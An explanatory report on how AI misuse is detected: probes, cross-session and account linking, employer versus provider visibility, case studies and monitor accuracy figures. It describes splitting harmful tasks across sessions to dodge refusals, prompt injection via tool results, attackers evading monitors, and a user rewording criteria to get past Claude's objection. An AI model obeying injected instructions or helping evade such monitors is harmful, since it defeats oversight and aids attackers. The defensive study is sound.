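Activations exist only on the machines that run the model. The provider sends back only text, so an employer or security vendor can't use a probe even if it can read the whole conversation. Publishing the activations wouldn't help much by itself, because each model represents information in its own way and a probe normally works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

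The company running a model is not always its developer. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft would be the one able to use a probe. An employer could also use one if it hosted an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

A security vendor could partly get around this restriction by running a copy of each employee's prompt through its own open-weight model and probing that model instead. Alfano and colleagues did something similar when they ran conversations written by other models through Beam to prepare their training data. But the vendor would have to pay to run a large model on every prompt, which removes the main reason for using a probe.

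### Detecting misuse across sessions

Some misuse becomes visible only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect.

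A programmer might ask about a software bug to fix it, an administrator might ask about remote access so that staff can work from home, and a manager choosing a security product might ask what it detects. Someone who asks all three questions about a company they don't work for may be planning a break-in. They may also be a consultant hired to test the company's defences, so the combination isn't proof of misuse.

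To notice that separate requests add up to misuse, the provider needs a record of earlier requests and a way to work out which ones belong together. It could keep a running risk score for each account, which is simple but wouldn't show how the requests were connected. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a more targeted method, in which the system retrieves earlier requests that seem to serve the same goal as a new one, and a classifier then assesses them as a group. A search for similar wording could miss the link, because a question about remote access may share few words with one about a software flaw.

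Experiments suggest this is a weakness in current safeguards. *Magnet* (2026) compared harmful tasks delivered in one message, over several turns, and in pieces to separate agents. Refusals made up a smaller share of failed attempts as the task was more spread out. The results varied considerably between models and tasks, but they support monitoring a person or organisation over time instead of treating every session as new.

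How often people split a harmful task across sessions is unknown. Finding out would require private logs, which outside researchers can't get. Cross-session detection depends on the provider keeping sensitive histories, and it can't link a new request to ones the provider has deleted. Someone who waits long enough between requests or uses several providers may escape notice.

### Linking accounts

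If one person uses several accounts, the provider first has to discover that they belong together. The accounts might share a payment card or network address, or send nearly identical instructions. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distil the model behind ChatGPT.

Small details also help investigators work out who is behind a group of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who wrote emails on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted ChatGPT in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland, and they mostly worked during mainland business hours. Neither fact would prove much alone, since each is true of many people.

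OpenAI can also search for ChatGPT's output on public websites. In the influence operations it reported in June 2026, it found the generated comments and cartoons on X. Some of the accounts posting them had also interacted with a second set of fake accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other, and OpenAI concluded that one network probably ran both. An account had also reused images from an older operation, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to establish a connection.

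### Human investigation

Besides automatic alerts, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as ways the company learns of suspicious activity. Investigators then review what a user was doing and how, and try to identify them if there is enough evidence. This is occasionally easy, as when a ChatGPT user in Cambodia gave his occupation as "scammer" while asking for tax advice.

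Larger cases take days or weeks to investigate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations where appropriate and working with the authorities. Deciding when to ban an account is difficult because an early ban limits the damage but may also end the provider's best view of the operation.

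A provider's investigation may extend beyond prompts. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators began with social media posts that ChatGPT had written. The posts led them to the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. Of the 36 articles they checked there, 34 were copied from other publications. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggested machine translation. ChatGPT had not written the website's articles, so investigators would have seen only the promotional part of the campaign if they had relied on its logs alone.

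Google has an unusually wide range of evidence because it also investigates break-ins for other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini with evidence from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. Google may have prevented a planned wide-scale attack.

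### Warnings, bans and stronger safeguards

A warning makes sense when a user may have misunderstood the rules or when the evidence is weak. Threat reports rarely cover such cases and mostly describe bans. A provider may ban one account or a group of linked accounts. In response to one romance scam, OpenAI banned both a group of ChatGPT accounts and an API customer, because the scammers were using both. If an API key is stolen, the provider has to cut off the thief without treating the key's owner as a criminal.

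A banned user can open another account or switch to a different AI system, so providers also try to make the misuse harder to repeat. After studying a year of malicious cyber activity, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk users. It also shares information with governments and other companies. Its September 2026 report includes network addresses and other technical traces that defenders can look for in their own systems, which may help them even if the attacker never uses Claude again.

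### What investigations have found

That September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in the seven areas of harm listed earlier. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse. They are good evidence of what some people have managed to do with AI, but they can't show how common such misuse is.

In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and revised it if so. According to Anthropic, an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

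Criminals also targeted the AI industry. One Russian-speaking group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Another group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a larger and more systematic analysis published by Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move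 between systems inside a network they had already broken into.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100. They assigned up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

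Changes in the kinds of help attackers asked for give some evidence that they really became more dangerous. Requests related to phishing, a common way into a network, became less frequent, while requests to find accounts inside a network became more frequent. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers and on Claude's assessment of the user's skill, so they are not a fully independent check on what Anthropic's systems detect.

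Guru and colleagues also limited their sample to accounts that Anthropic had banned and that had enough detail to analyse. The data therefore excludes attackers whom Anthropic never noticed, and they may be more careful. Mishcon de Reya adds that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that the analysis probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

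The analysis is more useful for deciding what to monitor. The typical account used 16 of the catalogued techniques. The espionage group from November 2025 used 30 and received the maximum risk score, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A monitor that only counts suspicious techniques could easily rank this group below a less dangerous user.

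### What happens outside the provider's service

A provider usually knows what a user asked for but not what they did with the answer. In the Cambodian romance scam, the scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim. The scammers may have exaggerated in reports to their bosses, and ChatGPT would have helped write those reports whether or not they were accurate.

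Influence operations are easier to follow because their output is public. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the use of AI. An operation may also depend on AI for only a small part of its work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America that hired local researchers. Much of what it published was the researchers' original work, and they apparently didn't know who employed them.

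The provider can see more of an operation when the attacker uses an agent, because the result of each command normally returns to the model before the next step. This is probably one reason Anthropic could describe some break-ins in detail, including the theft of more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. The provider may still lose track of the data once the attacker copies it elsewhere. Other companies may see parts of the same operation that the provider can't. Microsoft, for example, published its own account of how the Russian espionage group used hotel wifi to steal data and deliver malware.

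Many users also work with more than one model. OpenAI banned a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described using Chinese models on local machines, where OpenAI could not have seen the prompts. OpenAI might have recorded the refusal as a success if the user had not returned with the reports.

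## Working out which layer can see a given misuse

A prompt alone often doesn't show whether someone is misusing an AI system. An employer that finds customer data in a prompt still has to check whether the employee was allowed to use that data, and a provider that receives a request for attack code can't tell whether the target has agreed to be attacked. Another layer often has a record of the missing fact.

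The table below assumes that the employer has set up the tools described earlier and that the provider keeps records for its default period. "Yes" means a layer normally has the signal. "Partly" means it has the signal only for some users, devices or services.

| Signal | Employer | Network | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Job role and permission | Yes | Partly | No |
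| Full prompt | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Response | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| The model's internal state | No | No | Yes |
| Other sessions | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Other customers | No | Partly | Yes |
| Other providers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Later actions on company systems | Yes | Partly | Partly |

An employer knows its employees' legal names because it pays them. A network filter can attach a name to a request only if the employer has linked the filter to its staff accounts. The provider may have a phone number or payment card for a consumer account, but either could belong to someone else. For an API request, it may have only the key. Even the employer may identify the wrong person, because a login identifies an account and not the person typing.

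The provider is marked "no" for role and permission because it usually can't check what users say about their jobs. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is an exception for the people it admits, but confirming that someone defends computer systems doesn't show which systems they are currently allowed to attack. A network filter can apply different rules to HR and engineering, so it can roughly identify a user's role, but it can't detect whether their manager approved a particular use of a particular file.

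The provider must receive the whole prompt to answer it, so its entry for prompt text is "yes" even if it deletes the text immediately. The provider column applies to whoever runs the model, which may be a cloud platform or an employer hosting an open-weight model.

The provider's "yes" for other sessions and other customers can easily stop being true, because both depend on stored records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme, due to start in autumn 2026, in which the customer controls the cloud storage that holds the records used to detect misuse. This would presumably make it harder to compare one customer with another. The network vendor gets a "partly" because it can notice a new AI site spreading among its customers, even if it keeps their prompts separate.

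The employer and its network vendor can follow an employee from Claude to ChatGPT on a managed laptop. The two providers can't, although they sometimes share intelligence about particular groups.

The last row covers the company's own systems, where ordinary security logs record logins and file transfers. A provider sees some of this activity when its AI acts as an agent, but none of it if a person copies the AI's answer and runs it himself.

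### Client records in a personal account

Suppose an accountant uses her work laptop to paste the tax records of 40 clients into her own ChatGPT account and ask for reminder letters. Her firm forbids this.

Software in the browser could detect the clients' details first, before the text leaves the laptop. But it might not detect which account the employee was signed in to, which matters if the firm also pays for ChatGPT. OpenAI knows which account she used, but it would be easier for the firm to ask her.

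OpenAI has the complete prompt and knows that the account is personal. This is misuse because it breaks the firm's policy, and perhaps a promise to the clients, but OpenAI doesn't know about either.

If she photographs the records and uses an AI on her own phone, none of the firm's AI monitoring applies. The client database may have a record that she opened 40 files that afternoon, but opening client files is part of her job. The firm would probably find out only if she mentioned it or a client complained.

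### A security tester who asks for attack code

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Suppose a tester asks Claude for code that exploits a flaw in a client's VPN equipment. The client has signed a contract that allows the attack during the first two weeks of March.

An employer could use a rule that looks for malicious code, but a security firm would probably turn it off because it would constantly flag the staff's normal work. The provider is therefore the earliest layer likely to notice, since its probe can flag the request while the model is still processing it. However, the provider doesn't have the contract, while the tester's employer and the client both do.

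Some attackers work in security, so a provider that accepts professional credentials as proof of good intent could approve them. One of the Hunan students in Anthropic's September report had already interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

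The useful fact is whether this tester is allowed to attack this system on this date. The employer can look that up in a minute, so it makes sense for the provider to send the flagged request to someone who works there. Anthropic's new scheme seems to take a similar approach. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the principle that "the person doing that review needs to be one of their own".

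A reviewer at the firm could still approve the request and be wrong about how the tester will use the code. If he takes it home and uses it against a company that never hired him, his employer's logs won't show it. The provider might notice if he goes back to the AI for help with the new target.

### A stolen key, used for three weeks

The ShinyHunters affiliates who stole a customer's API key used it against organisations with no connection to that customer. According to Anthropic, they broke into a French retail chain and probed a blockchain-based identity platform. One of them also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website.

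Three kinds of record could have given this away.

A company's AI bill shows how much someone used its key, but not what for. A thief who triples the company's spending should stand out, but one who adds 5% probably won't. A French-speaking, politically motivated hacker made this sort of detection harder by collecting exposed keys and rotating his requests among them, so that his traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. He ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A company that reads its bill once a month could also easily open it after a three-week attack has finished. Daily spending alerts would help, at least against thieves who run up large charges.

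*The company's logs.* *Artificial authentication*, Graeber's guide from the security company Red Canary, explains what a company can log when it uses OpenAI's models on Azure. The standard log contains the caller's network address, the model, and the length of the request and response, but not their text. If the caller signs in through Microsoft's identity service, the log also identifies the account. If the caller uses an API key, the account field is empty, so it can't be used to tell the company's own software from someone using a stolen key.

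To record the text, the company has to put a gateway in front of the model and turn on the right setting. The gateway logs at most 8,192 bytes of each request, roughly three or four pages of English. An attacker's agent may well send much more.

Graeber also describes a test that doesn't require the text. A company can store its API key in a digital vault and have its software fetch the key whenever it makes a request. Each legitimate request should then have a matching entry in the vault's log within about two minutes. A thief who already has the key doesn't need to fetch it, so his requests have no match. The test would produce false alarms if the software fetched the key once and reused it all day. More simply, the company can restrict which networks may reach the model, so that a stolen key won't work from anywhere else.

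Graeber's example logs date from 2024 and cover one cloud service, so other customers may get less information. If a company's software calls a provider directly, the company's own logs don't show requests a thief makes with its key, but the company can compare its request total with the provider's. If its software logged 40,000 requests last week and the provider counted 55,000, either a developer forgot to log some requests or someone else is using the key.

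As the provider, Anthropic received the prompts, so only it could read what the attackers were asking for. It could also compare them with the customer's earlier requests. If a key has been used for a year to answer questions about parcel deliveries and is then used to attack a retailer, the change is suspicious even if the provider isn't sure about any single prompt. And if the provider has seen the fake police website under another account, it can connect the two accounts.

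There is some evidence that these comparisons matter in practice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems, staff or customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

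The company's logs could have given the earliest sign, when the first request came from an unfamiliar address, but only if the company kept such logs and someone had set up an alert. The logs would not have shown what the request was for. Anthropic could see that it was for an attack, but not whether the customer had authorised it, which the key's owner could have clarified by phone.

A company should therefore take two easy precautions: give its provider a security contact who will answer, and use a separate key for each application. If the key for a parcel-tracking chatbot is used for requests to attack a retailer, it is easier to recognise that the key has been stolen, and the company can cancel it without stopping its other applications.

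### Binance's own AI tool

ShinyHunters' affiliates took a customer's AI access and used it elsewhere. The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of Binance's AI tools from inside the company.

The operation began in June. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, reports that an engineer on Binance's wallet development team was trying to install an AI coding tool. He clicked a malicious advert and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance detected this, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had already learned his and his colleagues' roles.

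Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the rest of the sequence from Binance's own report:

- In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another employee, "Engineer B", to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software missed.
- On 20 October, the hackers used an internal AI tool through Engineer B's computer to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software.
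- On 29 October, they logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and launched the theft.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) mentions an internal alert about large transfers on 29 October, when the money was already leaving. Of the AI monitoring layers, the employer could have detected the misuse earliest, nine days before, if it kept records of what people asked the AI tool to do and which machines the tool reached.

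Such records might not have looked alarming, because the requests came from a real employee's work computer and engineers have ordinary reasons to connect to other machines. The records would not have shown that someone other than Engineer B was behind the requests. Engineer B had a clue, since he knew he had run a stranger's code on that computer.

He may not have realised that anything was wrong. But in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out that employees in this position have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the incident means admitting that they were interviewing for another job on a company laptop. Segal doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting such a mistake, which seems sensible and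 costs nothing.

Even without knowing who was typing, Binance could also have checked whether Engineer B's job gave him any reason to reach those two computers. The answer could have come from his manager or from a well-maintained list of permissions. If the tool had enforced such a list, Binance might not have needed to detect anything. The company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

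If an outside provider's model powered the tool, the provider might have seen an agent trying to get into other machines. But the requests would have come from Binance's account, and a provider can't easily tell an intruder from an administrator repairing a colleague's laptop. If Binance hosted the model itself, no outside provider would have seen anything.

AI monitoring would have been a small part of any defence in this case. Segal argues that none of the other steps, including a poisoned download, a fake recruiter and an overly broad permission, needed an AI model. Landymore's headline attributes the theft to "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software from loose instructions, but that seems too strong. Binance detected the June infection, which the engineer got from an advert, so there was no prompt to inspect.

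### Who holds the missing fact

Employers generally know more about the people involved and what they are allowed to do, while providers can see patterns across customers. A network vendor has a little of both kinds of information and is best placed to follow one employee between AI services.

To apply this to another misuse, it helps to identify the fact that makes the activity wrong and then ask who has a record of it. If an employee asks a chatbot to write death threats to his neighbour, that fact is in the prompt, and the provider can act without knowing anything about his job. If he asks for a summary of a competitor's price list, the wrong may lie in how he got the list. The provider is unlikely to know that. His employer might, but it may also want the list and so have a reason not to act.

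### When the employer is the wrongdoer

The rule works only if an employer with the relevant context uses it to stop misuse. LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news websites, knew who was writing the articles and presumably who was paying for them, but it had little reason to intervene because fake news was apparently its business.

The provider was the earliest layer with both the evidence and a reason to act. The second half of the rule doesn't fit well here either, because much of the evidence came from within one customer's account. Anthropic found that the operation repeatedly rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, using prompts with a fixed format. Outside Claude, the websites shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single account. Anthropic still couldn't confirm who had commissioned the work,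 because only the agency and its clients knew, and they had good reason to keep it secret.

At a radio station in the Central African Republic, the employer's monitoring of its staff was part of the misuse. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to manage the staff of Radio Lengo Songo and to produce material for the station that promoted Russia and attacked France. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and the operators had it help score employees' articles and recommend whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the user gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

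The first warning came from outside the three layers. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group that created the station. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, but the project's researchers, unlike Anthropic, knew who was behind the broadcasts.

Employer monitoring can fail even when only a single department or manager is responsible for the misuse. If a sales director tells his team to use AI to write fake customer reviews, and alerts about the team go to him, the monitoring won't achieve much. An employer can reduce this risk by sending alerts to someone outside the team's chain of command, such as an internal auditor, but that doesn't help if the company's owner is responsible.

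It also complicates letting customers review their own flagged activity. A reviewer at an honest security firm can check a tester's contract and clear him quickly. A reviewer at LKM would have had access to similar information, but also a reason to clear misuse, because his salary depended on the fake news.

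## Estimating how much misuse each layer catches

A layer that can detect a kind of misuse may still miss most of it, or raise so many false alarms that nobody finds the real cases. The public evidence is mostly laboratory tests and a few company statistics, and both are easy to misread because serious misuse is rare.

### Looking for 100 sessions in a million

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are serious misuse under its own rules. Its monitor flags 93.1% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. The session counts are invented, but the two rates are the main figures reported for a real activation probe.

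The monitor flags 93 of the 100 harmful sessions and 49,995 (5%) of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags are for harmful sessions. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than 4,000 hours to find all 93.

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When misuse is this rare, better recall barely changes precision. With perfect recall, the monitor would catch seven more harmful sessions, and precision would still be about 0.2%. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision.

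A second check, like the text monitor that Kramár and colleagues paired with a probe, can help much more. If it re-examines everything the probe flagged and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 84 true flags and 500 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 14% and the reviewer needs about 49 hours, but the second check discards nine real cases.

The 1% figure is optimistic if the two checks make similar mistakes. A probe might flag a harmless session because it resembles hacking, and a text monitor that reads the same session may well flag it for the same reason. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be under 2%.

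False alarms also add up across monitors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that can run at the same time, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, and their errors were independent, almost 10% of harmless sessions would get at least one flag. To limit total false alarms, a provider that runs many classifiers has to set a higher threshold for flagging on each one than it would if that classifier ran alone.

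### The Iris Cyber Probe

The 93.1% comes from Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe. Alfano and colleagues tested it on 6,282 agent sessions kept out of its training data. A language model had divided the sessions into passages and labelled each passage, and it labelled at least one as harmful in 2,828 sessions. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on a separate group of sessions so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless ones.

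The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, against 72.7% for the best text monitor, Kimi K3. The gap was much smaller for flagging whole sessions as harmful, where the probe scored 94.1% and Kimi K3 scored 92.6%. The probe is mainly better at finding where in a session the harm is. This matters to a provider that wants to stop an agent before it runs a particular command, and much less to one that wants a list of accounts to investigate.

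With a stricter threshold that allowed flags on only 1% of harmless validation sessions, the gap between sessions widened to 15.3 percentage points (80.2% against 64.9%). A provider with millions of sessions needs to keep false alarms rare, so this comparison is probably more relevant than the headline one.

The 5% false-positive rate doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic because the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. They included legitimate security work that looks a lot like an attack. Alfano and colleagues then applied the same threshold to 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, and the probe flagged far fewer of them. Its error rate also varied a lot within the main test set:

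| Source of harmless sessions | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding work | 0.56% |
| Reflection AI's own simulated attacks and security tasks | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data supplier | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan estimate is very imprecise, but a monitor's false-positive rate clearly depends on the provider's customers. A provider whose customers are mostly security firms should expect a much higher rate than one whose customers build websites.

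If all the harmless sessions in the earlier example were ordinary coding work, the probe would raise about 5,600 false alarms instead of 49,995. With the same second check, about 60% of the remaining flags would be real. For a general-purpose service, the share would presumably be between 14% and 60%. A provider can estimate its own false-positive rate fairly easily. Nearly all of its traffic is harmless, so the rate is close to the share of all sessions that the monitor flags.

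Even a 0.56% false alarm rate per session is too high to justify banning someone after one flag. If each session carried the same independent risk, a programmer who runs 500 sessions a year would have about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm. People who misuse the system repeatedly also give the monitor more chances to catch them, but those chances aren't fully independent, because whatever disguises one harmful session will often disguise the next.

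Recall also changes with the data. At the same threshold, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests when they arrived alone rather than within a long agent session. Training data made a large difference too. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a version trained only on Reflection AI's simulated sessions scored 0.94 on new simulated sessions but 0.70 on deployment and vendor sessions. Adding examples from those two sources to the training data raised the lower score to 0.84. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a LessWrong post on classifiers for malicious prompts, similarly warns that a classifier can have excellent test scores and fail completely on data unlike its training data.

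The labels may also be inaccurate. The same automated process labelled the training and test sessions, so part of the 93.1% may come from the probe having learned that process's biases. However, when the researchers read some of the supposedly harmless passages that the probe had flagged in harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful, so some of the probe's false alarms may have been correct.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attacker had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, and the probe flagged all but 87 of those successes. The 87 were spread over 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacker was trying to produce, and a criminal may need only one method that works. The attacker also had no information about the probe, and recall can fall sharply against attackers who do. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation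 Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) report that attackers who practised on their own copy of a monitor evaded detection at least 79% of the time against each existing monitor in the study.

### Flags that come too early

A monitor can correctly flag a conversation but do so at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), at the University of Oxford, set out to measure this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent works for a user. In some, the user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent. In others, the agent obeys a malicious instruction contained in an email or another tool result (a prompt injection). The set also includes harmless transcripts for comparison, and versions in which the agent refuses.

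The researchers defined a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent takes the step that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one 72-message transcript, for example, the user first asks for information about a company's staff portal, then for an email from "IT" to its employees. At message 25 the agent commits to sending the email, which is meant to trick employees into giving their passwords. It gathers the replies, logs in to the portal and, at message 68, sends the stolen data to the attacker. The window for flagging the misuse runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early because the user has asked only about a portal, and by message 71 the data has already been sent.

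The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, all of which read text rather than activations. The table shows how four of them performed on split-up requests when the monitor was the model Gemma 4 and could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without context | 78% | 33% |
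| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation as context | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes that a model has extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that judges overall intent scores best of the four on ordinary recall, the usual measure, but worst on timing. Ordinary recall counts a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript as a full success, even if the flag falls on a message where nothing has gone wrong yet. Almost all of the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that many fell on preparatory steps. In one case, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful.

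How much the timing of a flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider blocks the conversation immediately, it may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong. A reviewer who opens the case at that point might see only a question about a staff portal and clear the user. If the provider reviews conversations after they end, an early flag still leads the reviewer to the full transcript, so the timing matters much less.

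The measure is also a bit strict. The intent monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful message, which seems like a sensible time to raise an alarm. When the researchers accepted flags up to four messages early, the share with acceptable timing rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

The monitors handled refusals poorly. In one set of transcripts, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested. Such flags might be useful to an investigator looking for attempted misuse, but they are false alarms for a system that blocks harmful answers, because the agent gave none.

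Monitors that did well on one kind of attack also didn't necessarily do well on another. The intent monitor did little better than chance on prompt injection. The monitor that judged the agent's actions flagged 99.7% of the injection attacks, and its first flag fell inside the window in 95% of them. A provider that tested only split-up requests could easily pick the monitor that fails on injections.

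The exact percentages are uncertain. Gemma 4 wrote all of the agent's messages in the completed part of each transcript and simulated the new tool results, so the conversations may be less varied than real ones. Another language model labelled where the harm began in the split-up requests. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers also picked the thresholds using the transcripts they were scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timing scores on split-up requests by about 12 points on average.

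Pramod and colleagues chose not to report precision or scores based on it. About half of the transcripts in their main set of split-up requests are harmful. A monitor that catches 94% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has a precision of about 90%. If only 100 in a million sessions were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be about 0.09%.

The paper recommends starting from how many harmless conversations the provider has the capacity to review. If the provider can review 500 per million, the false-positive rate has to be 0.05% or less, which is 1/200 of the 10% rate in the paper's tests. Recall at that rate could be much lower than any figure in the table.

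### Anthropic's ban figures

Enforcement statistics have the advantage of describing real users. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and later editions of the same page give the number of accounts the company banned in each half-year and the number of appeals it received:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
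| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. That is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans, but neither percentage is the company's error rate.

The 11% describes only people who appealed, who are unlikely to be typical. Someone who lost access to years of work has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with 200 accounts may open another instead. But a determined fraudster might appeal every ban in the hope that one appeal succeeds, so it isn't clear whether 11% is too high or too low for banned users as a whole.

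The 0.4% is based on the assumption that everyone who didn't appeal was correctly banned, but some of them may have given up or not known that they could appeal. If Anthropic had wrongly banned 11% of all the banned accounts, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes instead of 42,000. There is no particular reason to believe the higher figure, but the published numbers aren't enough to rule it out. Reversals are also an imperfect count of mistakes, since a company may give a rule-breaker a second chance or reject an appeal from someone who did nothing wrong.

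Even an exact count of mistaken bans would give only the precision of Anthropic's bans. Calculating the false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless accounts.

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and appeals rose at nearly the same rate, but reversals rose about 25-fold, from 1,700 to 42,000. Reversals may have risen faster because Anthropic started banning people on weaker evidence or granting appeals more readily. A wave of automated sign-ups could explain much of the rise in bans, even if the number of people doing serious harm didn't change.

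Comparisons with earlier years are even less certain. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement only in terms of its usage policy, but by January 2026 its description also covered its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic may have always counted bans under all three and only changed the wording. It used the same description for the two most recent periods, so the change in description doesn't explain the jump between them.

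A breakdown by reason would make the figures much more useful. Anthropic gives a similar breakdown, by detection method, for child abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, which can't recognise new material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images.

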